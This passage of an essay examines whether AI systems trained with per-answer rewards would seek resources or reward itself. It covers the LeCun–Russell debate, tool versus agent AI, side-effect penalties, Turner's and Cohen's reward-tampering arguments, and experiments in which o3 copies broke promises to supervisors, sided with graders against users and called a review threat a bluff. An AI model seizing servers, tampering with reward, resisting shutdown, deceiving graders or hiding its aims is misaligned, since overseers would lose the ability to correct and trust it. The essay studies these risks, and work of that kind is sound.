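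The usual objection is that useful systems may not have utility functions with these limits. Results are easier to score than actions. For example, a firm knows its profit every evening, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. Developers could train an unrestricted system and then train a second one to copy only its acceptable actions, but that might roughly double the cost of training, and it requires building the unrestricted system first.

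Allowing a system more kinds of action also makes it more useful, so developers who restrict their systems may lose to rivals who don't. In *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, Steve argues that every safe design will have a more powerful and less safe rival, so people will have to agree on a limit somewhere. He thinks a rule that advanced AI may only put pixels on a screen is clearer and easier for outsiders to check than a limit on an agent's impact. He has since written that the post contains errors and doesn't reflect his current thinking. A commenter replied that people who remain formally in charge may make little difference, and that in fields such as high-frequency trading, leaving people out is itself an advantage.

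According to *Book Review* on the blog Slate Star Codex, Eric Drexler proposes using many narrow AI services instead of one general agent. He expects somebody to build a general agent anyway, and hopes the services will by then be good enough to defend against it.

The argument from decision theory shows that consistency alone doesn't make a capable system dangerous, but it can't show that developers will accept the drawbacks of a safer utility function or that training would produce one.

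### Charging for side effects

A penalty for side effects lowers the score of harmful actions without ruling any out. The crudest version gives an oracle infinitely negative utility if it affects the world in any way except through its answers. *Dreams of Friendliness* objects that no computer could satisfy this, because computing moves electrons through transistors and a spinning hard drive exerts a slight gravitational pull on everything around it. These disturbances are minute, but they can grow, as a butterfly's wingbeat might lead to a hurricane. Every available action therefore scores minus infinity, and the system has no basis for choosing between them. Even a tiny unavoidable chance of an infinite penalty has the same result.

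The objection rules out a ban on all effects, but a penalty that grows with the size of the effect can avoid it. Designers then have to decide how to measure size and what to compare the world with. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures size by how much harder an action makes it to reach other states of the world. Breaking a vase, for example, makes every state in which that vase is intact unreachable.

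A poor comparison creates bad incentives of its own. If the penalty compares the world with how it was at the start, the system has reason to stop people from changing anything. If the penalty compares the world with one in which the system never acted, the system may undo its own good work. For example, after curing patients, it could lower its penalty by making sure they die anyway. The paper's preferred comparison is with what would happen if the system did nothing at the current step.

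It also rejects a simpler measure based only on whether the system could still return to the comparison state. Once the system has broken one vase, it can't return, so breaking a hundred more adds no penalty. Measuring how many states have become harder to reach avoids this problem.

A measure that counts only lost possibilities might miss much of what is wrong with seizing servers, because the theft gives the system more possibilities. The paper compares its method with a more general one, attainable utility, which measures how an action changes the system's ability to achieve a range of other goals. If the designers penalise increases in that ability as well as decreases, the system incurs a large penalty for taking servers even when this damages nothing.

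To deter seizure, a penalty has to be large compared with what the system could gain. Suppose the original machine, with no cap on its score, loses a trillion points for any attempt at seizure. Success is worth 10¹⁸ points, so an attempt is still worthwhile if its chance of success is above about one in a million, compared with one in a billion without the penalty. With the cap of one point and a 0.999 chance of earning it honestly, seizure can add at most 0.001 points. A penalty of 0.002 points makes every attempt a loss, even one that is certain to succeed.

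A penalty based on the size of the system's effects would still have to detect the theft. A copy of the system on one spare computer changes almost nothing in the world, whereas a correct answer about a disease might change millions of lives, so the penalty would be far larger for the answer than for the copy. Exempting answers from the penalty would bring back the incentive to pursue the goal by influencing whoever reads them.

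## Would anyone give a powerful system such a goal?

Caps, deadlines and penalties help only if designers use them, and many AI researchers think designers obviously would. These researchers accept that a machine rewarded for every answer, without limit, might seize resources. But they argue that nobody would give that goal to a machine able to take over a data centre, because engineers test what they build and add safeguards.

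In the 2012 forum discussion, one participant suggested that an oracle asked to design a robot might hide an extra function in the plans. A sceptic replied that this assumed a kind of design "that nobody would deliberately create, if it is possible at all".

Karnofsky made a similar prediction in his 2011 emails with Tallinn. He expected developers to use an early general AI in clearly safe ways, such as asking it how to improve its own code and then considering the suggestions. He didn't expect them to give it an open-ended task and full authority to act in the world. His evidence was that almost all software so far had made predictions and suggestions for a human partner, and that people had waited until they were very confident it was safe before connecting a program to something that acts.

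### Why would anyone leave out the brakes?

The best-known version of the objection comes from Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that AI never had to evolve and so has no survival instinct that would make it want to dominate others. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the public argument that followed on Facebook.

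Stuart Russell, the textbook author, replied with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, however unlikely the person is to interfere. Zador objected that killing people is risky because they retaliate. Russell answered that he was describing the best plan in the small world he had defined. In that world, pressing the button has no downside for the robot, so the break-even probability of interference is zero.

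LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world. He wrote that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguard terms. They would also have to be rather incompetent to leave themselves no way of adding terms when something unforeseen went wrong. He compared Russell's warning to pointing out that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true but no reason to expect anyone to build such cars.

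LeCun also argued that the robot no longer needs to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, and that a machine built only to stop a rogue AI would beat it if the two had similar computing power. The first argument doesn't apply to a reward of one point per answer, because there is always another question to answer. A guard machine would make seizing resources less likely to succeed, but it isn't relevant to whether anyone would build a machine that might try. On that question, LeCun's case depends on the safeguard terms and on people's ability to change them.

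In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker goes further and calls such scenarios self-refuting. He says they require people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI and idiotic enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. He points out that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, because governments and engineers studied the accidents and changed their rules and designs.

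Pinker also thinks the AI would have to be absurdly stupid to misread a request so badly, because balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are part of intelligence. This is the weaker half of his argument, since he says in the same essay that being smart is not the same as wanting something. A machine that wanted only more answered questions could understand exactly what its makers had meant, and it would have no conflicting goals to balance.

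His claim about engineers doesn't have this problem. But the safety record he cites came largely from learning after accidents, so it is a less reliable guide to a technology whose first serious accident might be irreversible.

### Failures that nobody thought of

Russell's main reply is that designers can guard only against failures that occur to them. In Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (2020), a recorded conversation, Pinker observed that even a car's designers have more than one goal. They want it to travel quickly, but they also fit brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. Russell answered that any number of goals still adds up to one ranking of possible futures, and that the ranking will leave things out. A designer who includes a thousand things people care about may have missed a million others. Nobody lists the colour of the sky, for example, because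 nobody is thinking of changing it, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

A maximiser will often push whatever its designers left out of its goal to an extreme if this helps with something they included. Suppose a town has 100 megawatts of electricity for its servers, hospital and waterworks. A machine rewarded only for answering questions would send all 100 to the servers. If the designers added a rule that the hospital must get the 20 megawatts it needs, the machine would send the other 80 to the servers and none to the waterworks.

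Pinker's other safeguard is testing. Russell pointed out that Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of arithmetic problems and still missed a fault that made some results wrong. Testing a powerful planner would be much harder, because the tests would have to cover all the ways it could use the world to reach its objective. The toy model also suggests that a machine could pass tests without trying to deceive the testers. It answers questions when its chance of successfully seizing resources is below the break-even probability, so it would pass any test that gave it no good opportunity to seize them.

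In the 2019 debate, LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, since in his view Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found it unremarkable, because bad side effects had appeared and the company had dealt with them.

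I think the example damages LeCun's claim about what people would choose, but supports his claim that they can correct mistakes.

Like a count of answers, a count of clicks has no upper limit, and skilled engineers used it at an enormous scale. But they used it to tune what people saw, and nothing in the episode suggests that the system planned to protect that objective. Facebook could change it at any time. A capable planner built to maximize clicks would expect fewer of them after such a change and would have a reason to prevent it, so LeCun's plan to add terms to the objective later works only if people act before the system can stop them.

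By the end of the debate, the two men disagreed less than their tone suggested. LeCun proposed that nobody can predict all the effects of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives. He thought they might still disagree about the risk of accidentally building a very powerful system whose bad objective nobody could change. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who moderated the exchange, suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but Russell would not. Russell told Pinker in 2020 that he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because he expected early warnings.

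Alex Turner, who worked on the power-seeking theorems and blogs as TurnTrout, complains that neither side discussed the right question, which is how likely it is, given what we believe about the objectives an agent might have, that seeking power would be optimal or that the agent would learn to do it. Russell's robot shows that some simple objectives are dangerous, and LeCun's brakes show that designers can avoid some of the danger, but we can't learn from either how often designers would miss something important. They are unlikely to miss the danger in the point-per-answer objective, since people have been writing about goals like it for more than twenty years. Russell's reply is more persuasive about objectives whose faults are harder to see.

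### A short program around a safe adviser

Even if the designers build only an adviser, someone else can supply the open-ended goal. Tallinn's "master" program, a loop that carries out whatever the adviser recommends, needs little more than a measurable target, such as the number of questions answered.

Tallinn called this an inherent instability in the adviser design. Somebody might attach the loop on purpose, or a bug might have the same effect. He added that even someone trying to gain power with the adviser could destroy the world by accident, through a bug in the loop or an ambiguous question.

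The adviser might even recommend the loop. According to *Tools want to become agents*, a system that looks for the best way to use its owner's resources should notice that it is one of those resources, perhaps the most effective. The best plan might therefore be for the owner to let it act.

This reply holds even if most developers are careful. Suppose 20 developers have a powerful adviser, and each has a 95% chance of never attaching a dangerous loop. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them ever attaches one is only about 36%. These numbers are invented, and a law or shared standard could make the developers' choices much safer. But the claim that "nobody" would do this is false if even one developer does. Bengio raised this worry in the 2019 debate when he asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person would act stupidly or greedily.

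Competition makes restraint harder. Tallinn suggested that rival groups with advisers would feel great pressure to improve their predictions, sabotage each other, and reduce the time an adviser spends waiting for its user. Karnofsky agreed, especially about sabotage, but didn't think it mattered much because he expected the first reckless person with such an adviser to gain control of the world before there were several. The danger he describes comes from a person's ambitions and doesn't require a machine with its own goal.

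*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern, explains how much waiting for people slows a system down. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, no improvement to the program can make the decision more than twice as fast. Suppose an adviser program forms a plan in one second and its owner checks it for ten minutes. A faster program can save at most one second, but removing the owner's check makes the process about 600 times faster.

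The owner's checks may also stop being useful. Gwern gives the example of advanced chess, in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, wins increasingly came from the human opponent's mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong move.

Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to calculate and what to look up can learn more efficiently than one that can't. An agent can also always behave like a tool by only communicating, so with enough experience to learn when acting is unhelpful, it should do at least as well as a tool.

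These arguments make a good case that people will build agents, and people have already done so. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which warns about superintelligence, says AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want this and it makes business sense. Karnofsky's expectation that software would remain an adviser looks much less plausible than it did in 2011.

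But an agent need not have an open-ended goal. A reader of Gwern's essay who works in high-frequency trading replied that there are many steps between giving advice and being fully autonomous, and more between autonomy and maximising a utility function over the whole world. The reader said that trading programs are among the most autonomous AI systems in use, yet firms tightly restrict what they can do. Choosing training examples is also a very limited kind of action. Customers want an agent that finishes their work quickly, and they gain nothing if it then steals servers to do more. Competition therefore encourages companies to remove human checks, but gives them much less reason to choose open-ended goals, which would make those checks essential.

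The exception is a business whose own target is open-ended. A company that earns money from each answer would like to sell as many as possible, and its managers might well tell an agent to do that. Whether the agent would treat the instruction as permission to do anything depends on its training.

### Goals that nobody writes down

LeCun and Pinker imagine an engineer who writes an objective and remembers to include the safeguards. Developers of a language model instead choose examples and rewards, and training adjusts billions of numbers until the model behaves as they want, or nearly so. No line of code sets the goal that the finished model pursues, so the developers' good judgement about goals is less protection than it seems.

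In 2019, LeCun told Russell that developers train AI systems in advance to optimise an objective, and that the systems then do their tasks without regard to it. This is a good reason not to assume that a model's goal is whatever its training rewarded. But it also undermines his claim that AI will be much easier to control than people because engineers can directly modify its objective function. If the finished system doesn't use an objective function, rewriting the function will change nothing until the engineers train the system again. Safeguards have to come from training too, and they may not work quite as the designers intended.

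If Anyone Builds It argues that engineers can't make an AI a docile tool by wishing for one, and that AIs tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective. The first claim follows from how developers make these systems. The second is about what training produces, so only evidence from trained systems can settle it. However careful or careless the developer is, a model could end up with a goal nobody would have chosen, or with no lasting goal at all.

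### What DeepSeek rewarded

Training with verifiable rewards looks at first much like giving a machine a point for each answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes using this method to train a model called R1-Zero on problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. In mathematics, the model had to give its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so that the program could compare it with the known result. For problems from programming competitions, a compiler ran the model's code on test cases. The model also earned an equally weighted reward for placing its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek didn't reward any particular way of reasoning.

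At each training step, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each. Over 10,400 steps, it gave about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek could have trained a second neural network to judge the answers. It avoided this for reasoning tasks because it had found that such judges are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. The model can learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly, whether or not it is good. Retraining the judge would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. LeCun could fairly cite this as a case of engineers foreseeing a flaw in an objective and designing around it, although the flaw they had in mind was that a model could earn points it didn't deserve, not that it could seize computers.

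DeepSeek also rewarded correct answers one episode at a time, whereas the point-per-answer objective rewards a lifetime total. DeepSeek's software decided how many questions the model received, and the training method scored each answer relative to the other answers to the same question. Nothing in this calculation rewarded the model for obtaining more questions or running longer.

By March 2025, *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) had called large-scale reinforcement learning, or training by reward, a "transformative post-training paradigm" for reasoning, citing DeepSeek-R1 as its example. This shows that the approach was important by then, but not how many laboratories use verifiable rewards now. The approach is attractive because, according to DeepSeek, it mainly requires hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power, and people don't have to write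 out large numbers of solutions. DeepSeek also expected to train the next version of its model to use tools such as search engines, because suitable training environments were not hard to build. Rewards for correct answers would then shape a system that also takes actions.

### What developers add

A model trained only to solve checkable problems makes a poor product. R1-Zero's answers mixed languages and were hard to read, so DeepSeek used several more training stages to produce the finished model, R1. For general requests, it used trained models to judge answers. It trained the helpfulness judge on 66,000 pairs of answers and the safety judge on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe.

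These judges are close to the safeguard terms that LeCun had in mind, but DeepSeek used them sparingly. It added the general requests and the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because it found that longer training on such rewards could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek had considered this kind of judge too easy to exploit in mathematics, but it used one to score safe behaviour, which is much harder to check than a sum.

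DeepSeek rated the model's safety as moderate by itself and better with a separate risk control system. It released the model publicly and warned that further training by others could weaken the built-in protections. Even a conscientious developer can't promise that everyone who later trains the model will keep its safeguards.

Developers can also put safeguards into words. In the 2019 debate, the AI researcher Francesca Rossi suggested giving a coffee-fetching robot guidelines and priorities, so that it could understand that coffee isn't worth killing for. A developer could tell a model to fail a task rather than take anything without permission. A model that followed this rule would leave the servers alone even if stealing them were the only way to answer another question. But the rule works only if training makes the model follow it, and Rossi accepted that getting machines to share people's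 values was still a research challenge.

A less rule-bound approach would be to train a model to serve the intent behind its instructions. If a manager asked such a model to answer as many questions as possible, it should do so only in ways the manager would accept. The point-per-answer objective is almost the opposite, because it rewards only the number of answers.

Tests may reveal that training hasn't produced the behaviour the developer wanted. Suppose a company finds that its new model deceives people and goes beyond its authorised tasks, so it cancels the release. Pinker could point out that the engineers tested their product, found a fault and held it back at some cost to the business. But the same engineers would also have trained a model with tendencies they didn't want and had strong reasons to avoid. And cancelling the release wouldn't protect the public from the rogue deployments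 that METR studied, which would begin inside the company.

LeCun, Pinker and Karnofsky are therefore probably right that no serious developer would deliberately tell a powerful planner to maximise only the number of answers it gives over its lifetime. DeepSeek's reward wasn't such a count, and the company added rewards for helpfulness and safety before it released R1. But the argument that developers wouldn't choose such a goal is much less reassuring about a user who attaches a crude goal to somebody else's model, and even less reassuring about goals that emerge in training without anyone choosing them.

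## Does a system rewarded for answers come to want the reward?

In training, a reward of one is a number in a calculation that changes the model, and the model need never see it. DeepSeek's method for questions with checkable answers shows how this works. Suppose the model attempts the same question eight times. It builds each attempt piece by piece, partly at random, so the attempts differ. A program compares the final answers with the known result and finds that two are correct. The rewards are therefore two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.433. Each attempt then gets a weight:

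weight = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

A correct attempt has a weight of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and a wrong one about −0.58. The training software adjusts the model's billions of numbers to make the text of the correct attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these weights. Other terms in the calculation keep each change small.

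The weight applies to the whole attempt, including parts that had nothing to do with the result. Suppose the model rechecked its arithmetic in both correct attempts and in one wrong one. Rechecking then gets a net push of about 2.9. If, in one correct attempt and three wrong ones, the model remarked on what the checker would look for, the pushes cancel out. Over many questions, training strengthens habits that appear at a higher rate in correct attempts than in wrong ones.

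The ones and zeros go to the training software and don't appear in the text the model reads. If all eight attempts are correct, every reward equals the mean, so the group doesn't change the model, even though every attempt got the highest possible score. Once training is over, the developers can switch off the checker without changing how the model answers.

Shifting both rewards by the same amount makes no difference either. If a correct answer earned zero and a wrong one earned minus one, the weights would still be 1.73 and −0.58, and training would produce the same model. But the two scales are nearly opposite as lifetime objectives. A maximiser that gains a point for every correct answer would do best by answering as many questions as possible, while one that loses a point for every mistake would do best by never answering. Since both scales lead to identical training, the size of the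 reward can't be what makes a model want more questions.

### Turner's pizza

Alex Turner, who worked on the power-seeking theorems, made a more general argument in his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target". He holds that reward strengthens whatever calculations led to it, and these need not include any thought of reward. For example, when a person eats pizza with friends, the taste sets off reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that came before the bite, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby. Someone who had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be might come to care more about reward itself, but most of the thoughts that lead to eating pizza are about other things.

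Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. He questions the common expectation that the robot would grab the button once it worked out what the button does, since the b​utton has so far strengthened only thoughts about rubbish. If the robot cares about clearing rubbish, it has a reason to leave the button alone, much as people turn down addictive drugs to avoid addiction. Pressing the button would strengthen the habit of pressing it, and the robot would then clear less rubbish.

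Training keeps whatever scores best, but Turner argues that this doesn't mean it will eventually keep a system that aims at the score, because evolution selected people for passing on their genes and most people want other things. Training favors wanting anything that always accompanies the reward as much as wanting the reward itself. If a robot scores only by reaching a red door, a robot that wants red doors will do as well as one that wants the score.

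Turner limited the argument to training methods that adjust behaviour directly, as the group-relative update does. It doesn't cover a program that predicts how much reward each plan would bring and picks the plan with the most, because the program's designers have written reward in as its goal. People disagree about how much this exception matters. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, an online question about Turner's essay, Gwern disagreed with Turner and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

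Turner has since given up one of his 2022 arguments, which assumed that a system would form its goals before it knew what reward was. Language models have read about rewards, graders and AI systems that chase high scores before this kind of training begins, so thoughts about reward can occur in their earliest attempts, and training can strengthen those thoughts. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, but he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a system that mainly wants the reward signal.

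### Cohen's magic box

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach a much more alarming conclusion about a different kind of system, an advanced planner that must learn its goal from its observations, including its rewards. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the idea with a magic box. The box displays a number between zero and one that accurately reports how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the planner as its reward.

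Everything the planner has seen fits two theories of its reward. The reward could be the number on the box or the number that reaches the camera. A planner that believed the first theory would try to improve the world. To test them, it could hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would match the number on the paper, so the planner would drop the first theory and start trying to control what the camera sees.

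The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The planner forms theories about its surroundings, including the source of its reward, at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it sees the value of finding out more.
3. It doesn't begin with overwhelming confidence in the box theory over the camera theory.
4. Testing the theories costs it little.
5. There is some way for it to take control of the world, and so of its reward.
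6. It will probably beat weaker opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

A small calculation shows why the planner would run the test. Suppose the box usually reads 0.6, the planner gives the camera theory a 1% chance, and running the test means giving up one step's reward. If the camera theory is right and the planner can take over the camera, it gains 0.4 a step from then on. Over a million steps, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000,000 = 4,000, which is far more than the reward it gives up. Over five steps, the expected gain is 0.02, which is less than the reward it gives up, so a planner that counted only the next five rewards wouldn't run the test.

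A planner that holds up a card reading "1" earns full reward only until somebody takes the card away. Changing the number in the computer's memory has the same weakness, because people would notice and switch the machine off. Cohen therefore expects the planner to secure the whole reward channel against interference, because more protection always makes the reward a little more certain. He imagines it building defences against comets with energy that people need for growing food. This planner seeks resources to protect its reward, whereas the point-per-answer machine also seeks them to answer more questions.

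The cap of one point per step raises the break-even probability, as the daily quota did for the machine that counts answers. If each step lasts a day and the shutdown risks are the same as before, ordinary operation is worth 600 points and a successful takeover is worth a million, so the planner needs a better than 1 in 1,700 chance of success to favor a takeover. A planner with good prospects would easily exceed that threshold.

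### Which assumptions might fail?

In a follow-up post, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen estimates how likely his assumptions are to fail in a world where many groups run extremely advanced agents without trying to avoid the problem. He gives a 40% chance that the second assumption fails for at least 40% of those agents, and a 30% chance that the fourth fails for at least 30% of them. He deliberately leaned these guesses towards safety, but they show that he finds these two assumptions the weakest parts of the argument.

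Cohen's critics mostly attack the first assumption, because it presupposes that the planner is trying to get reward at all. He replies that nothing could be superhumanly good at collecting reward in unfamiliar settings without trying to. For example, a system that has to play one new video game after another, with 50 tries at each, must work out what raises the score and then pursue it.

This is a good argument that the system pays attention to the score, but it doesn't show why the system wants the score. A keen player studies how a game awards points but doesn't want to edit the score file, because faking the score wouldn't count as winning. One reader of the post gave the example of a monk who knows narcotics would feel better than any meditation but refuses them because they would change what he cares about.

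The video-game argument also requires a system that sees its rewards as it goes along. In the group-relative update, the model sees no score between attempts, so it can't experiment on its rewards as the planner does. It can still guess from a task what a grader is likely to check.

Cohen accepts that the third assumption fails for a chess program, because "I score by winning" is a far simpler theory than one involving a planet, a computer and an observer. The second theory would be less far-fetched for a system that must understand computers and people to do its work. The fourth assumption fails for a system that pursues only its next few rewards. BoMAI, a boxed design that Cohen helped create, is based on this idea. His interviewer questioned the fifth assumption because large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agreed that it is hard, but he thinks a sufficiently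 advanced system would probably find a way. He also doesn't expect a rival system to prevent it, because he assumes that two equally advanced systems would cooperate to secure both their rewards.

### Four things that training could leave behind

Turner and Cohen disagree partly because they have different kinds of system in mind, and we can't tell from a high training score which kind we have. Suppose the answer key mistakenly gives 17 where the true answer is 19, and the model has learned both facts. Its answer would depend on whether training had led it to seek the reward or to answer correctly.

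A system that wants correct answers writes 19. If it wants only to get the present question right, it has no reason to seek more questions, though it might still take computers to solve or recheck a very hard one. If it wants as many correct answers as possible, the argument for seizing resources applies almost unchanged. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue more generally that pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes tends to end in catastrophe once a system is capable enough. They also note that most known reward hacking has been benign. Their conclusion applies to a trained model only if training has given it such a goal.

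The narrower goal is enough to explain good performance in training like DeepSeek's, which never rewarded the model for getting more questions. But such training also wouldn't have penalized a wish for more questions, as long as the model never acted on it.

A system that wants the score writes 17. The scope of its goal matters here too. If it wants a high mark only for the present answer, it might deceive the grader, or take over the grader's computer if it could do so before the mark came in, but it would gain nothing from a plan that would not work until next year. A system that wants the largest total over its lifetime is very close to the machine in the thought experiment, and Cohen's argument about securing the reward channel also applies to it.

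Training might instead produce a bundle of habits with no overall goal. Such a system might write 19 because it usually reports the result of its working, or 17 because it usually matches a key when it sees one. The argument about seizing resources doesn't apply to this system, because it doesn't compare futures by a single standard. It could still take a server without permission if "get more computing power when the job is slow" were one of its habits. The theft would serve no larger plan, so the system would have no particular reason to defend the server afterwards.

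The last possibility is a system that has some unrelated goal and scored well because good scores helped it pursue that goal. For example, it might want to keep its present aims and expect developers to retrain it if it did badly. It writes 17 as long as it believes the score affects what happens to it, and after that it writes whatever suits its goal. If the hidden goal is open-ended and resources would serve it, the argument applies in full, and the system also has a reason to look harmless until it has a good chance of seizing them.

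Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, describe a way to predict which patterns of thought training will favour. It involves estimating what actions a pattern would lead to, and how much those actions would increase the pattern's influence on the model that the developer eventually releases. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, uses this method to identify three families of motive that maximise this influence. Fitness-seekers want the influence itself or something close to it, such as reward. Schemers want something that the influence would bring them. The third family consists of makeshift bundles of other motives. All three can score equally well, so predicting which one training will produce requires further evidence, such as which motives arise more easily in training.

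### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The faulty answer key suggests an experiment in which researchers change what a model believes its grader rewards and see whether its behaviour changes too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment on copies of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during training that rewarded ability and before any safety training.

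They trained two versions of each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The documents for one version described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The documents for the other swapped these preferences. Each version then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool during a coding task. It could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

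| Saved copy of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader "rewards" finishing | Broke the promise when the grader "rewards" honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A similar change occurred with harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later copies sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of these other authorities, the results changed much less during training, so the later copies hadn't simply become more obedient to whatever they had read.

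This is strong evidence that reward-based training can make a model care, in some sense, about what its grader wants. But it comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and Højmark and colleagues warn that the invented documents may have had other effects on the models. Their measure also can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. The models were responding to what they thought would earn a good mark on the current task, and they had no chance to seek more tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether they would want a higher lifetime total.

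*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* comes closer to Turner's own test of whether a system would give up the task to get the reward. The model receives an instruction to output one kind of number and a hint that a different kind will earn the reward. The late copy of o3 followed the hint more often than either the early copy or the released model. It did so even when it had to decode the hint from an obscure programming language, but not when the label on the number was "cost" or "loss". It still sometimes followed the hint when warned that this was misaligned or that a person would review its reasoning. In some cases it reasoned that the threat of review was a bluff.

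Some readers concluded that the model wanted only reward on the current episode, which would make it one of the less worrying kinds of model. The reply in the comments on the post was that nobody could tell, because the model's reasoning was so convoluted that it supported almost any interpretation.

### What models write about reward

Models also mention graders unprompted. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied this at OpenAI in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, where "metagaming" means reasoning about marking or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, much as a tabletop player might use knowledge their character doesn't have. Over the same stretch of o3's training, the model went from writing that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of such tests to doing so in 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. Metagaming in general also rose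 on tests of ability. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because metagaming increased on one test while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

A system can reason about a grader without wanting its approval. A student who wonders what the examiner is looking for may want the mark, or may just be trying to understand a vague question. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare during this part of o3's training, even as the model wrote more and more about reward.

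Written reasoning may also leave things out. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where the task didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. When researchers weakened the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model acted differently and earned less reward, so the representation was affecting its behaviour.

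### Different aims in different settings

The four possible results can coexist in one model, which might want the user's approval in a chat and the grader's approval in a programming task that resembles its training. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of setting, rather than of the model as a whole.

OpenAI's figures fit this view. Between the late copy of o3 and the released model, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% on a test about falsifying records, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% on an impossible programming task. In a sample of ordinary ChatGPT use, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of model turns, though those turns may have come from other models. The drop on the first test may mean that the model learned to behave well for good reasons, or that it learned not to write its reasoning down.

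If a model's aims change with its setting, no single count of points describes what it pursues, and it would be poorly suited to the long plans in the thought experiment. A model that stole a server to pass a programming test might have no use for it an hour later, when it was helping somebody with a letter. If it had a 90% chance of keeping the same aim through each change of setting, it would have only about a 35% chance of still having that aim after ten changes.

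This offers less protection during a long task. A model can now work on a single software project for many hours, and companies train models heavily on programming, where cues about grading are common. Even if the model's aim lasted only as long as the project, a theft that helped finish the project could serve that aim.

The aims may also become more uniform. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models' misalignment as "somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like fitness-seeking, and it considers fitness-seeking notably safer than classic scheming. A capable AI system might also notice that its aims conflict and settle on one. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the behavioral selection model leaves out such reflection, so the model can't predict which aim the system would settle on.

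## What have systems rewarded for correct answers done in practice?

The best-documented effect of rewarding correct answers is that models guess. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues explain why in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Suppose a right answer scores one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores zero. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.05, which is better than admitting ignorance. If training keeps whatever scores best, it will produce guessing even in a model that has no goals.

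DeepSeek's method shows how this could happen. In the earlier example of eight attempts with two correct answers, an attempt that ended in "I don't know" would get the same weight as a confident mistake, about −0.58. Training would make both the honest reply and the mistake less likely.

OpenAI, where Kalai works, compared two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered nearly everything and got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model ranks first by correct answers. If a point were deducted for each mistake, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4.

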